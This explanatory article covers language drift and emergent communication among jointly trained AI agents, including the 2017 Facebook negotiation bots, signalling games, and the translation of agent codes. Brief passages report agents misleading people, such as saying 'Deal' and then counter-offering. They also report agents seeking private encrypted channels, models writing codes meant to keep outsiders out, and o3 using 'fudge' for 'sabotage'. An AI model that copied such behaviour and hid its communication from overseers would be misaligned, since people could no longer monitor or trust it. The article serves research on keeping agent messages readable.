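# Language drift between jointly trained AI agents

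## Speakers, listeners and the games that train them together

Language drift occurs when AI agents' language moves away from human usage as they train together on a task. Two agents may start with passable English and earn a reward whenever they succeed as a pair. After enough training, they can end up exchanging strings that work well for them but confuse or subtly mislead human readers. Much of the research on this problem uses small laboratory games that are simple enough to follow move by move.

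An agent is a program that receives observations and takes actions. Some of its actions send a message, which is a string of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The speaker is the agent that writes the message and the listener is the agent that must act on it, though many papers call them sender and receiver. *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) formalises this setup. Sending a message does not itself change an agent's reward, and training pushes the agents to maximise the sum of their rewards. The paper defines a language as a set of valid messages plus a mapping that gives each pair of an observation and a message a number between 0 and 1. The mapping that a particular group of agents uses is its protocol. English captions for photographs fit the definition, and so does any arbitrary code.

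### One round, two pictures

In one round of a referential game, the speaker sees a photograph of a dog on a beach. The listener sees the same photograph and one of a cat on a sofa, but is not told which one the speaker saw. The speaker sends two words, "dog sand". The listener compares the message with both pictures and picks the dog, and each agent receives one point. If the listener had picked the cat, neither would have received a point. Training repeats the round thousands of times with new pictures and adjusts the weights of both networks to make success more likely. Researchers call it joint training when both agents change in response to their shared reward, and self-play when the agents practise with each other without a human.

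Published versions are larger. Lowe and colleagues hid the target among nine randomly drawn distractors, so a random guess succeeds one time in ten, and allowed messages of up to 15 words from a vocabulary of 100. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, lists other variants in which the listener reconstructs the object instead of picking it out, or can ask for more information before choosing. In a wider family of games, the agents navigate, bargain or move things, and messages only help them do it.

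### Lewis's signalling game

Brandizzi traces the referential game to the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the usual view of conventions as that they are "up to us". For example, Americans drive on the right, though nothing in nature required it. Lewis's signalling game applies this idea to meaning.

In the smallest version of the game, the world is in one of two states, and only the sender can see which. The sender has two signals, such as a raised flag and a lowered one. The receiver sees the signal and performs one of two acts, and each state has exactly one right act. *Communication and Representation* (2020), a philosophical paper on such models, describes the players' strategies as two rules, one from states to signals and one from signals to acts. Together, these rules map states to acts. The payoffs depend only on that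 mapping, so the payoff table lists states and acts but not signals.

The sender has four possible fixed rules (raise the flag in the first state only, in the second only, always, never) and the receiver also has four, which makes sixteen combinations. If the two states are equally likely, two combinations succeed every time and two fail every time. In the other twelve, at least one player ignores what it sees, and the pair succeeds half the time. Lewis called the perfect combinations signalling systems. A raised flag means the first state in one of them and the second state in the other. With ten states and ten signals, there are 3,628,800 signalling systems. If the signals are English words, one of those systems may match English usage, but its payoff is no higher than the others'.

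### How a reward reaches the words

A neural speaker computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary and then samples one. Networks normally learn by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would alter the result, but this calculation fails at the sampling step because words are discrete, with no intermediate word between "dog" and "cat". Researchers commonly get around this problem in two ways.

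The older one, REINFORCE, is a policy-gradient method, which means it directly adjusts the probabilities of actions according to how well they turned out. The speaker samples a message and receives a score r at the end of the round. For each word in the message, training then moves the weights in the direction (r − μ) × ∇ log p(word), where μ is a running average of earlier scores and ∇ log p(word) is the change in the weights that would make that word more probable. If μ is 0.5 and "dog sand" earns a score of 1, both words become somewhat more likely the next time the speaker sees a similar picture, even if the listener made no use of "sand". Such accidental credit tends to cancel out over many rounds, but it adds a lot of noise in the meantime.

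The straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, which Lowe and colleagues used for their agents, turns the listener's mistakes into a detailed correction for each of the speaker's words. The program adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each word's probability and picks the word with the highest total, which is equivalent to drawing a word at random according to those probabilities. It also computes a soft version of the same choice, a blend such as 0.9 "dog" and 0.1 "cat", which varies smoothly with the weights. The listener receives only the chosen word, but the program corrects the weights using the slope of the blend, as if the blend had been the message. The corrections are somewhat inaccurate because the speaker never sent the blend.

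The speaker learns from a score under REINFORCE and from the slope of the listener's error under the Gumbel method. Neither quantity includes a term for whether the message is in English. In the formulas of Lowe and colleagues, the self-play loss contains the target picture, the distractors and the speaker's message, while the human captions enter only through separate losses for supervised learning, in which a network imitates human examples. Any English the agents still use after a stretch of pure self-play is left over from earlier training.

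### What counts as drift

Some agents start with random weights, so their symbols have no meaning until the agents use them in the game. The study of the codes they develop is called emergent communication. Other agents learn to imitate human text, such as captions or recorded dialogues, before they train on the task. Only these agents can drift in the sense used here, because drift is a departure from the human language they started with. Drift may damage the grammar, the match between words and what they refer to, or how a listener interprets a fluent, true sentence.

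Drift also differs from ordinary error, which further training tends to repair. If a speaker mistakes a blurry cat for a dog and writes "dog", the listener picks the wrong picture and the pair loses the point. If the speaker instead writes "dog" for every cat and the listener reliably picks the cat, the pair scores full marks, so the reward does not push training to change anything. A person who replaced the listener would be misled in both cases, because they would read "dog" as English.

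### The negotiating agents of 2017

The problem became widely known through a bargaining experiment at Facebook's AI laboratory. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) built agents that divide a small pool of books, hats and balls by talking in English. (Mike Lewis is not the philosopher Lewis.) Each agent had its own private values for the items, which totalled 10 points. Unlike the players in a referential game, the agents earned separate scores and had partly opposed interests. But if they reported different deals, or reached none, both got zero. Each agent therefore gained from being understood by the other, whether or not a human could understand them.

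Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 bargaining dialogues between people and trained a small recurrent network, which reads and writes text word by word, to imitate them. The network wrote fluently but conceded too easily. They then trained it against a copy of itself, using REINFORCE to raise the probability of outputs that led to good deals. When they updated both agents, the language diverged from human usage, which their paper mentions in only one sentence.

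The Atlantic printed one of the transcripts, which Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduced. One agent offers variations on "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops, and the other repeatedly answers "balls have zero to me to me to me". A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a successful deal. Snopes quotes an example from Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, of how that could work: an agent might say "the" five times to mean that it wants five copies of an item. His example explains the principle, but neither it nor the paper decodes the transcript. The repetition may have partly expressed quantities and partly been noise that did the agents no harm.

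Lewis and colleagues limited the damage in two ways. They updated only one agent and kept its partner fixed as the original imitator of humans, so that the partner would not understand a private code. They also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. Facebook wrote in its post on the work that supervised learning was meant to teach the mapping between language and meaning, and reinforcement learning to help decide which utterance to use. The reinforcement update does not enforce that division, because both kinds of learning change the same weights, so the fixed partner and the human data had to preserve the mapping.

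The safeguards worked, though not completely. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word in real human messages, rose about 7 per cent, from 5.47 for the pure imitator to 5.86 after reinforcement. A second test, which ranked complete human messages by the probability the model gave them, showed almost no change. Lewis and colleagues warn that a gap from human messages may also reflect different decisions about what to say, and their results support this. When they kept the imitator's weights unchanged but added rollouts, in which it simulates possible continuations before each message, it ranked human messages much worse, although its language model was the same. Lowe and colleagues later wrote that the interleaved training avoided language drift, which slightly overstates these results. They also describe the method as freezing the speaker, although the frozen model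 in the 2017 experiment was the partner, which both read and wrote.

Training against a fixed partner also has drawbacks. Against the frozen imitator, the reinforced agent averaged 7.1 points to its opponent's 4.2. Against people it averaged only 4.3, below the plain imitator's 4.7, and 67.3 per cent of its dialogues ended in a deal, compared with 76.5 per cent for the plain imitator. It had learned tactics suited to one particular opponent, such as rephrasing the same demand every turn until the other side gave in. The agent that combined reinforcement with rollouts also learned to say "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. The authors suspect that in the human dialogues, messages beginning this way usually came at the end, when partners rarely went on bargaining, so the phrase looked like a good way to get an offer accepted. If they are right,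 the agent had begun to use a fluent phrase differently from people, even with both safeguards in place.

### The "secret language" story

Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own*, traces how this became a scare. Facebook published its post on 14 June 2017. A month later, the design site Co.Design ran an article on AI inventing languages, with a short sample of the garbled dialogue. Between 30 July and 1 August, several outlets reported that Facebook had shut its AI down because the bots had started talking in their own language.

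The researchers immediately denied the headlines about a shutdown. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Mike Lewis told Snopes. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the runs in which English had decayed and used known techniques to preserve it in later ones. In a post quoted in Netimperative's *Facebook seeks to calm AI fears after bots ‘invent own language’* (2017), Batra pointed out that changing an experiment's parameters is not "shutting down AI". If it were, every researcher who stopped a job on a machine would be doing the same. Even The Independent, which had run one of the shutdown headlines, reported that fear had played no part in the decision.

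Some of the corrections introduced a smaller mistake. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reported that the team had found and fixed a software bug. By the researchers' account, the software did what they had told it to do. Batra said there was "no reward to sticking to English language". More usefully, the article quotes Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student and later the first author of the 2020 paper on self-play, who called the effect "a very general phenomenon" and attributed it to the agents' narrow tasks.

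The episode came up again in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posted about wanting private, encrypted channels. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) explains why the resemblance is superficial. The models behind those agents had fixed weights, so no reward was changing their language as they posted. The science fiction in their training text would lead them to ask for secret channels, and that text very likely included coverage of the Facebook bots. Kahn does expect that agents that keep learning by reinforcement while cooperating might develop codes that people would struggle to monitor.

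In 2017, freezing one partner protected the agents' English fairly well, but it meant giving up joint training, and the resulting agent did worse with people than the imitation-trained agent it started from. The practical question for anyone who builds such systems is how to train agents together while keeping the human meaning of their messages, and how a reader can check after training whether that meaning survived.

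## Codes that agents invent from scratch

Agents trained to communicate can start with human language, as Facebook's negotiators did, or with meaningless symbols. Many researchers of the time chose meaningless symbols, hoping that cooperation would produce something like human language without the expense of collecting human examples. But in pilot experiments, *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) found that agents could succeed in a referential game with codes that didn't necessarily match the meanings of natural language. Luc Steels's "Talking Heads" robots, left to interact with each other, had also developed a language that was little like a human one.

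### One symbol for a photograph

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used photographs of 463 kinds of object from 20 broad categories, such as mammals and weapons. In each round of their referential game, both agents saw two photographs of different kinds of object, and the speaker sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. After 50,000 training games, the pairs succeeded in 99 to 100 per cent of test rounds.

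The meaning of the symbols is less clear. A speaker with a generic network used just two of them for all 463 kinds of object. Lazaridou and colleagues read these as a rough division between living and non-living things, but that division alone cannot explain how the agents won 99 per cent of rounds. If living and non-living things came up equally often, half of the pairs would contain two things of the same class. The listener would have to guess on those, and the agents would win only about 75 per cent of rounds. The symbols must also have carried some other information about how the two photographs differed.

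Another speaker, whose network compared the two photographs feature by feature, used up to 58 symbols. To see whether the symbols had word-like meanings, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol the speaker most often used for them. They then calculated purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. The best score was 46 per cent, 27 percentage points above that of a random assignment. They also showed the agents different photographs of the same kinds of object, such as a Chihuahua to the speaker and a Boston terrier to the listener, so that they could not rely on the details of one picture. In a comparable setting, purity rose from 41 to 45 per cent, but its margin over chance fell from 23 points to 21.

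Human data made a much bigger difference. When the speaker alternated between the game and an ordinary labelling task with 100 object names, purity rose to 70 per cent and the agents still won nearly every round. People shown the speaker's word and two pictures picked the right picture 68 per cent of the time, although few of the pictures showed any of the labelled objects. Some of these correct choices relied on association. For example, the speaker used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw that pair chose correctly.

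### Success on pure noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both versions of the game without the labelling task. They calculated how similar each pair of photographs was in the speaker's internal representation, in the listener's, and in the image features that both agents received as input, then correlated the three lists of similarities. After successful training with identical photographs, the speaker's similarities correlated with the listener's at 0.98, but each correlated with the input's at only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 for the speaker. A photograph of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input but 0.94 for the speaker.

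Bouchacourt and Baroni next replaced the photographs with random numbers. Agents trained on identical photographs still succeeded in 95 per cent of rounds, and agents trained on different photographs in 87 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the researchers swapped which of two random inputs was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. They concluded that the agents used the symbols to compare the two inputs on some obscure low-level property, not to name kinds of object.

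The agents received features from a fixed, pretrained image network, and *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that such experiments cannot show how the agents' own vision would develop alongside their code. Still, the result gives reason for caution about labeling symbols by looking at the pictures they accompany. Objects in one category probably share low-level features too, so the labels could look plausible and be wrong.

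### Combining symbols

Someone who has seen red circles and blue squares can describe a red square, because "red" and "square" keep their meanings when combined. A code with this property is compositional. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied when it appears. One agent saw an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, 64 objects in all. The other agent could not see the object and had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. It asked a one-symbol question and received a one-symbol answer, twice, and then gave its verdict. The agents trained on 80 per cent of the objects and reached a perfect score on them in every setting. They differed on the remaining objects:

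| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answering agent remembers the first round | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

With 64 answer symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, so the agents had no agreed pair for new objects. With 12 answer symbols, exactly enough for one per attribute value, the agents still did not give each value its own symbol. Two successive answers allow 144 combinations and each task needs only 16, so the agents assigned combinations arbitrarily, and the second symbol had no meaning without the first.

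The symbols acquired stable meanings only when Kottur and colleagues cut the possible answers to four and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. The questioning agent then used Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour, and the answer 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X. An outsider could learn this code from a short table. But the researchers had to choose these limits to suit a world whose attributes they already knew, and the agents still failed on a quarter of the new objects.

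Later work supports the idea that agents develop compositional codes only under certain conditions. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) summarises a study by Resnick and colleagues, which found that a compositional code cannot emerge if the channel is too narrow, and that a network with too much capacity can memorise instead of developing one. Dividing the information among more speakers also helps. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), 54 per cent of runs produced a compositional code when two agents shared the observations, and all 80 runs did when four agents shared them.

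### Long messages for common things

Human languages tend to give common things short names. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether invented codes do too. A speaker received one of 1,000 inputs and sent a message of up to 30 symbols, from which a listener had to name the input. The most common input came up 13 per cent of the time, and the rarest came up a thousand times less often. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message, weighted by how often each input occurred, was 29.4 symbols long, compared with 3.7 letters for common English words by the same measure. The most frequent inputs got the longest messages, often consisting of one symbol repeated many times.

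Chaabouni and colleagues traced the long messages to the listener. Before training, speakers did not favor long messages, but listeners' internal states differed more for long messages than for short ones, which made the long ones easier to tell apart. The reward did not penalize length. When the researchers added a penalty for each symbol, the average length fell to 7.2 symbols and frequent inputs got shorter messages, as in human languages. But fewer runs learned to communicate, and none did when the penalty was too heavy.

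### Translating by matching beliefs

A translator might let people read the agents' code without the agents having to change it. Ordinary machine translation learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but nobody has such pairs for an invented code. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) instead treats two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. "Neuralese" is the paper's word for the messages in its games, which were vectors of 64 numbers.

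Let p(z | x) be the probability that a speaker in situation x sends message z. A listener who receives z can work backwards with Bayes' rule:

p(x | z) = p(z | x) p(x) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′)

where the sum runs over all possible situations x′. Andreas and colleagues estimated p(z | x) for the agents from their trained networks, and for people from human data on the same task. For each agent message z, they then looked for the human phrase z′ with the smallest divergence between the two beliefs:

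D = Σ p(x | z) log [p(x | z) / p(x | z′)]

D is zero when the beliefs are identical. The full method also takes into account what the listener can see, and averages over situations.

An example adapted from theirs illustrates the rule. A target is equally likely to be a large triangle, a small pentagon or a large hexagon. The agents have a separate message for each, while the human players describe only the number of sides, saying "few" for the triangle and "many" for the other two. Given the agents' hexagon message, the probability of the hexagon is 1. Given "many", it is 1/2, so D = log 2, about 0.69. Given "few", it is 0, so D is infinite. The hexagon message is therefore translated as "many", which is true but doesn't distinguish the hexagon from the pentagon.

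Suppose the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target. The agents always succeed. A person who hears "many" has to guess, and will be right at most two times in three across the three shapes. If the translator had used "few" for the hexagon, the person would have pulled the correct lever but believed that the target was a triangle. Andreas and colleagues preferred translations that give people true beliefs to ones that lead them to the right action, because they wanted people to understand the agents. Anyone checking messages for safety or honesty would also want true beliefs.

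They also proved that, with this choice, the translated pair earns at most √(2D) less than a pair with a common language, provided that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the listener acts rationally on its beliefs. If D is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. In the shapes example, √(2D) is about 1.18, which is more than the entire reward, so the bound guarantees nothing when people lack a word for a distinction that the agents rely on.

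The method beat both randomly chosen phrases and a conventional translation criterion in games about colours and birds. It worked less well in a driving game, where two cars that could not see each other had to reach their goals without colliding. In one test, a listener had to say which of two situations a message came from, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Agents reading each other's messages were right 85 per cent of the time, and a simulated human reading human messages was right 77 per cent. The simulated human scored 57 per cent on agent messages translated into English, and agents scored 61 per cent on translated human messages. The method can only choose among phrases that people used in the same game, so it needs human players and cannot express an idea that none of them voiced.

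Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, removed the need for human players by training a translation system on messages from image games and a separate collection of English captions. The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 on BLEU, a 0–100 measure of word overlap with human captions, against 0.07 for messages from untrained agents. The same approach scored 5.7 on Chinese captions, so the low scores partly reflect the system. It usually identified the main subject of a picture but sometimes added things that were not there, in one case a mouse. A reader who sees only the English cannot tell which details came from the message and which the system added. Levy and colleagues also found that translation quality on the same images was uncorrelated between training runs. They infer that each run produces its own code, which would mean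 building a new translator for each one.

### Codes from language-model agents

Language models start with English, so any code they invent is built on top of it. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues had existing models play a referential game with ten images, without further training. When limited to one word, GPT-4o coined words such as "Surfdog" without being asked to invent a language. When the researchers asked it for a concise language, it described flags in codes of about ten characters. A second copy found the target from these codes 89 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent from plain English of about the same length.

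Fifteen people who did not know the code identified 43 per cent of flags from GPT-4o's one-word descriptions, compared with 85 per cent from plain English. GPT-4o scored 71 per cent on the one-word descriptions when it, too, was not given the code. The plain English descriptions had up to five words, so some of the drop in people's scores comes from the code's brevity. These codes are easier to decode than those of the older agents because the model writes an English definition for each new word, which a reader with the list can look up. Carmeli and colleagues also found that models can produce codes meant to keep outsiders from understanding them.

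Models do not always shorten their language when they could. People who refer to the same object repeatedly use fewer words by the second mention, but GPT-5 agents barely did so in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026). *GlossoGen* (2026) reports language change among language-model agents in cooperative tasks that require communication. The partner may also matter. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), people and language models learned an artificial vocabulary and used it in games. According to Carmeli and colleagues' summary, mixed pairs developed more human-like conventions. These experiments show that fluent models can depart from ordinary English under a length limit or an instruction, but not that agents starting from nothing arrive at a language people can read.

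### Whether to invent first and translate later

For a designer who needs readable messages, the evidence is against letting agents invent a code and translating it afterward. A successful code may refer to things that no human phrase describes, and then even the best translation misleads. Belief matching also requires human examples from the same task, which the designer could use to teach the speaker English at the start. Lowe and colleagues found that agents do better when supervised training on human data comes before self-play than when it comes after.

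Translation is still worth trying on agents already trained with a code of their own. Levy and colleagues suggest translating a message into English and back into the code, then checking how much of its detail the original listener can still recover, but they did not run this check. Agents that start with English don't need a translator, but their language can still drift.

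## Why a shared reward lets words change meaning

Agents that begin with fluent English already have a language that works, so it isn't obvious why training on a task would change it. Part of the answer lies in the formula for what a pair of agents earns. Suppose the speaker sends message m in situation o with probability I(m | o), and the listener responds to m with action a with probability E(a | m). The pair's expected reward is

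J = Σ p(o) I(m | o) E(a | m) R(o, a)

where the sum runs over all situations, messages and actions, p(o) is how often each situation comes up, and R(o, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation o. As in Lewis's signalling game, R leaves out the message. If both agents swap "red" and "blue" everywhere, each term of the sum returns under a different label and the total stays the same.

This symmetry explains why the reward doesn't hold English in place. It doesn't explain why agents would leave English, since they gain nothing by ending up with an equally good code. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, show how it can happen in a game small enough to solve on paper. (This is Mike Lewis of the Facebook negotiation work.)

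### Two phrases and two buttons

The speaker sees a triangle or a square, equally often, and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The listener sees only the phrase and pushes either the red or the blue button. The pair earns a reward of 1 if the listener pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise.

Each agent has a single adjustable number. For the speaker it is θ_I, the probability of sending the correct English phrase. For the listener it is θ_E, the probability of doing what the phrase means in English. (The subscripts come from "instructor" and "executor", the paper's names for the two roles.) The pair succeeds if both agents follow English, or if both depart from it and their errors cancel:

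J = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E) = ½ + 2(θ_I − ½)(θ_E − ½)

The second form shows that the pair beats guessing whenever the two numbers are both above one half or both below it. The agents always win if both numbers are 1, which means they speak English, but they also always win if both are 0, which means "push red" refers to the blue button.

Training moves each number in the direction that raises J. The slope of J with respect to θ_I is 2θ_E − 1, and the slope with respect to θ_E is 2θ_I − 1. The paper's version of J is half as large, which slows learning by half but leads to the same place, so in its units of time

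dθ_I/dt = θ_E − ½
dθ_E/dt = θ_I − ½

Training therefore pushes each agent in a direction that depends only on its partner's current habits. If the speaker sends the wrong phrase more than half the time, training pushes the listener away from the English meaning, no matter how well the listener knows English.

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives the whole course of training. Let s = θ_I + θ_E − 1 and d = θ_E − θ_I. Then ds/dt = s and dd/dt = −d, so s grows as e^t and d shrinks as e^−t. With starting values s₀ and d₀,

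θ_I = ½ + ½(s₀e^t − d₀e^−t)
θ_E = ½ + ½(s₀e^t + d₀e^−t)

These formulas hold until one number reaches 0 or 1. It then stays there, and the other number follows it to the same end. The agents always come to agree because their difference shrinks, and the sign of s₀ determines what they agree on. If the starting values add up to more than 1, the pair ends with English. If they add up to less than 1, the pair ends with the reverse. The second case is the paper's Proposition 1.

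Take a listener that starts at 0.6, so it has learned some English, and pair it with a speaker that starts at either 0.3 or 0.5:

| Time | Speaker from 0.3 | Its listener | Reward | Speaker from 0.5 | Its listener | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
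| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the speaker starts at 0.3, s₀ is −0.1 and d₀ is 0.3. The listener's number is then ½ − 0.05e^t + 0.15e^−t, which crosses one half when e^2t = 3, at t ≈ 0.55. The speaker moves slightly towards the English meaning until then, because the listener still favours it. After that, both move towards the reversed code. When the speaker starts at 0.5, s₀ is +0.1 and the pair keeps the English meaning. The reward rises throughout in both cases, and by t = 2 it is the same to two decimal places, so the reward curve would not show which pair still uses the English meaning.

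### How far the two-number model reaches

If both agents start above one half, their numbers add up to more than 1 and English always survives. The model therefore produces drift only when one agent starts out getting English wrong more often than right. That can easily happen in the systems Jacob and colleagues study, where builders typically pretrain the listener on human data to supply the English. If the speaker's starting value were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a listener at 0.6 would end up reversed 40 per cent of the time, and one at 0.9 would 10 per cent of the time. But the model doesn't explain why Facebook's negotiators drifted, since both began as fluent imitators of people.

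The model also simplifies in ways that Jacob and colleagues acknowledge. Because it describes each agent with a single number, it assumes that different phrases lead to different behaviour. The speaker cannot say "push red" for everything, or misuse one phrase while using the other properly, as a real network can. The equations also describe smooth, average learning, whereas real agents learn from a limited number of sampled rounds, so chance can affect the result. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes an urn model in which the speaker keeps one urn for each situation, with one ball in it for each message. The speaker draws a ball to choose a message and adds another of the same kind after a success. With two messages, a single early success raises the probability of that message from 1/2 to 2/3. For a pair whose numbers add up to nearly 1, a few lucky rounds could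 decide which language it ends up with.

Real tasks are also less symmetric than the button game, where English and its reverse earn exactly the same reward. Jacob and colleagues trained agents on MiniRTS, a strategy game in which the speaker issues orders such as "create spearman" and the listener controls the army. The agents first imitated 76,045 orders and responses from human players, then trained jointly to win. Their win rate against scripted opponents rose from 30.3 to 65.7 per cent. The speaker could choose only among the 500 most common human orders, so its grammar couldn't decay, but the listener still sometimes built a different unit from the one ordered.

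The word "swordman" was especially exposed. The game's rules make spearmen slightly stronger overall, so a listener that happens to misread "swordman" as "spearman" wins a little more often. Jacob and colleagues suspect that this pushed the word's meaning further than others. If so, the reward actively favoured the wrong reading, and good English at the start would not have been enough to protect the word. (The same paper finds that training one listener with several speakers on different tasks reduces the drift.)

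### A different code in each direction

Agents in the button game end up agreeing on what each phrase means, but agents in the game from *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) may not. The speaker sees a red or a green light. The listener, in another room, opens or closes a switch. Both receive +1 or −1, but neither knows which action is correct for which light, and the speaker never sees what the listener did. The agents swap roles between rounds and invent their own signals.

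Across 1,000 runs, pairs of agents reached an average reward of 1.00 after 10,000 rounds. Kondylidis and colleagues then checked whether the speaker would have acted as the listener did if it had received its own signal. In about 40 per cent of runs the speaker would always have done the same as the listener, and in another 40 per cent it never would have.

Suppose the red light calls for closing the switch. Agent 1 sends signal A for red, and agent 2 has learned to close the switch on A. Agent 2 sends B for red, and agent 1 has learned to close the switch on B. Every round succeeds, but A means "red" when agent 1 sends it and "green" when agent 2 does. Neither agent can notice the mismatch, because neither knows that red goes with closing. The disagreement showed up only when a third agent joined, and after another 10,000 rounds the average reward had recovered only to 0.80.

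These agents kept separate records for speaking and for listening, which makes such a split easy. An agent that reads and writes with the same weights, as Facebook's negotiators did, would probably be harder to split this way. Still, the experiment shows that a perfect reward requires only that each speaker's rule fits its listener's rule.

### Other causes, and the signs they leave

The form that drift takes depends on the details of training, and different causes often leave different marks on the messages.

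**Co-adaptation.** A speaker and listener that learn together can settle on a meaning that the words don't have in English. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used a referential game with pairs of clip-art scenes. To rule out bad English as an explanation, they let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. Every message was therefore fluent and true. They then let the shared reward change more and more of the two networks:

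| What the reward could change | Success with the training partner | Success with a human listener |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also the speaker's vision | 92% | 90% |
| Also the listener's vision | 96% | 88% |

In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess which one was meant. The trained listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had agreed on some extra meaning, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow or that the target picture was darker. The text gives no sign of such an agreement. The evidence for it is that the trained listener identifies the target better than a human reader does.

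Holding the listener fixed largely prevents this, as *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes, but the speaker can still drift by learning to exploit statistical quirks in the listener's responses. A word's meaning can also change within one model. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites a report that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in the text it writes to itself before answering.

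Training on a task reward can make a speaker forget its language, because the reward usually adjusts the same weights that produce the speaker's grammar. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained an image-captioning network on the reward alone, it lost much of its English and produced messages such as "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many times. Its success with its own partner on hard picture pairs rose from 77 to 82 per cent, while its success with people fell from 78 to 62. The messages no longer shared any three-word sequence with human captions. Forgetting damages the language broadly, including words unrelated to the task, so an ordinary language model will assign the messages very low probability.

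Words can change meaning even when the grammar is protected. Lazaridou and colleagues also froze the captioning network and trained only a second component, which chose among 20 of its captions. The sentences stayed mostly fluent, but the reward sometimes shifted the meanings of words, and one message described a tent on the ground as "in the tree".

Agents that are not penalized for length can end up with needlessly long messages, as in the 1,000-input game described earlier. The extra length usually shows up as padding, often one symbol or word repeated. Chaabouni and colleagues point to a similar result in people, an experiment by Kanwal and colleagues in which players using an artificial language preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort.

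IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* gave a popular but doubtful account of the 2017 bots, reporting that the program could work faster by bypassing English. The repetitions in the published transcript make the messages longer, and the training formula that Lewis and colleagues published doesn't penalize length. Repetition alone doesn't show whether the agents repeat words because length isn't penalized or because the network has forgotten its grammar. Training again with a small length penalty would help to distinguish these causes. If the agents still repeat words, forgetting is the more likely cause, or the repetition carries information that they need.

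Human grammar often repeats information that a shared reward doesn't encourage agents to repeat. In "two dogs are barking", the word "two", the ending of "dogs" and the verb "are" all show that there is more than one dog. A listener that has learned this from "two" earns no extra reward from the other markers, so training doesn't preserve them. Articles, endings and helper verbs disappear while the content words survive. For a human reader, this is often the mildest kind of drift, unless the speaker drops a word whose information appears nowhere else in the message.

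None of these causes requires an intention to hide anything. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the 2017 bots, told Fortune (2026) that people attribute intentions to things that have "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations".

### When change is not decay

Human languages also drop redundant parts. English lost most of its case endings, and people don't consider it broken. Brandizzi observes a basic similarity between drift in machines and change in human languages, which is that speakers adapt to shared conventions. If the same pressures produce the same changes, some of what looks like decay might be normal linguistic behaviour.

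Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2023) tested this with a system called NeLLCom in *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents*. They built on an experiment by Fedzechkina and colleagues, who taught people one of two miniature languages over three days. Both languages put the verb last and attached an optional marker to two thirds of the objects. In one, the subject always came first, so the marker was redundant. In the other, subject and object came in either order equally often, so a sentence without the marker, such as "Tom Jerry chase", could mean that Tom chased Jerry or that Jerry chased Tom.

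Lian and colleagues first taught the two languages to pairs of neural agents by imitation, using a world of 720 possible events. The agents reproduced the proportions they had seen and showed no human-like preferences. The pairs then trained together on a shared reward for getting the event across, which did not favour short sentences, and both languages changed.

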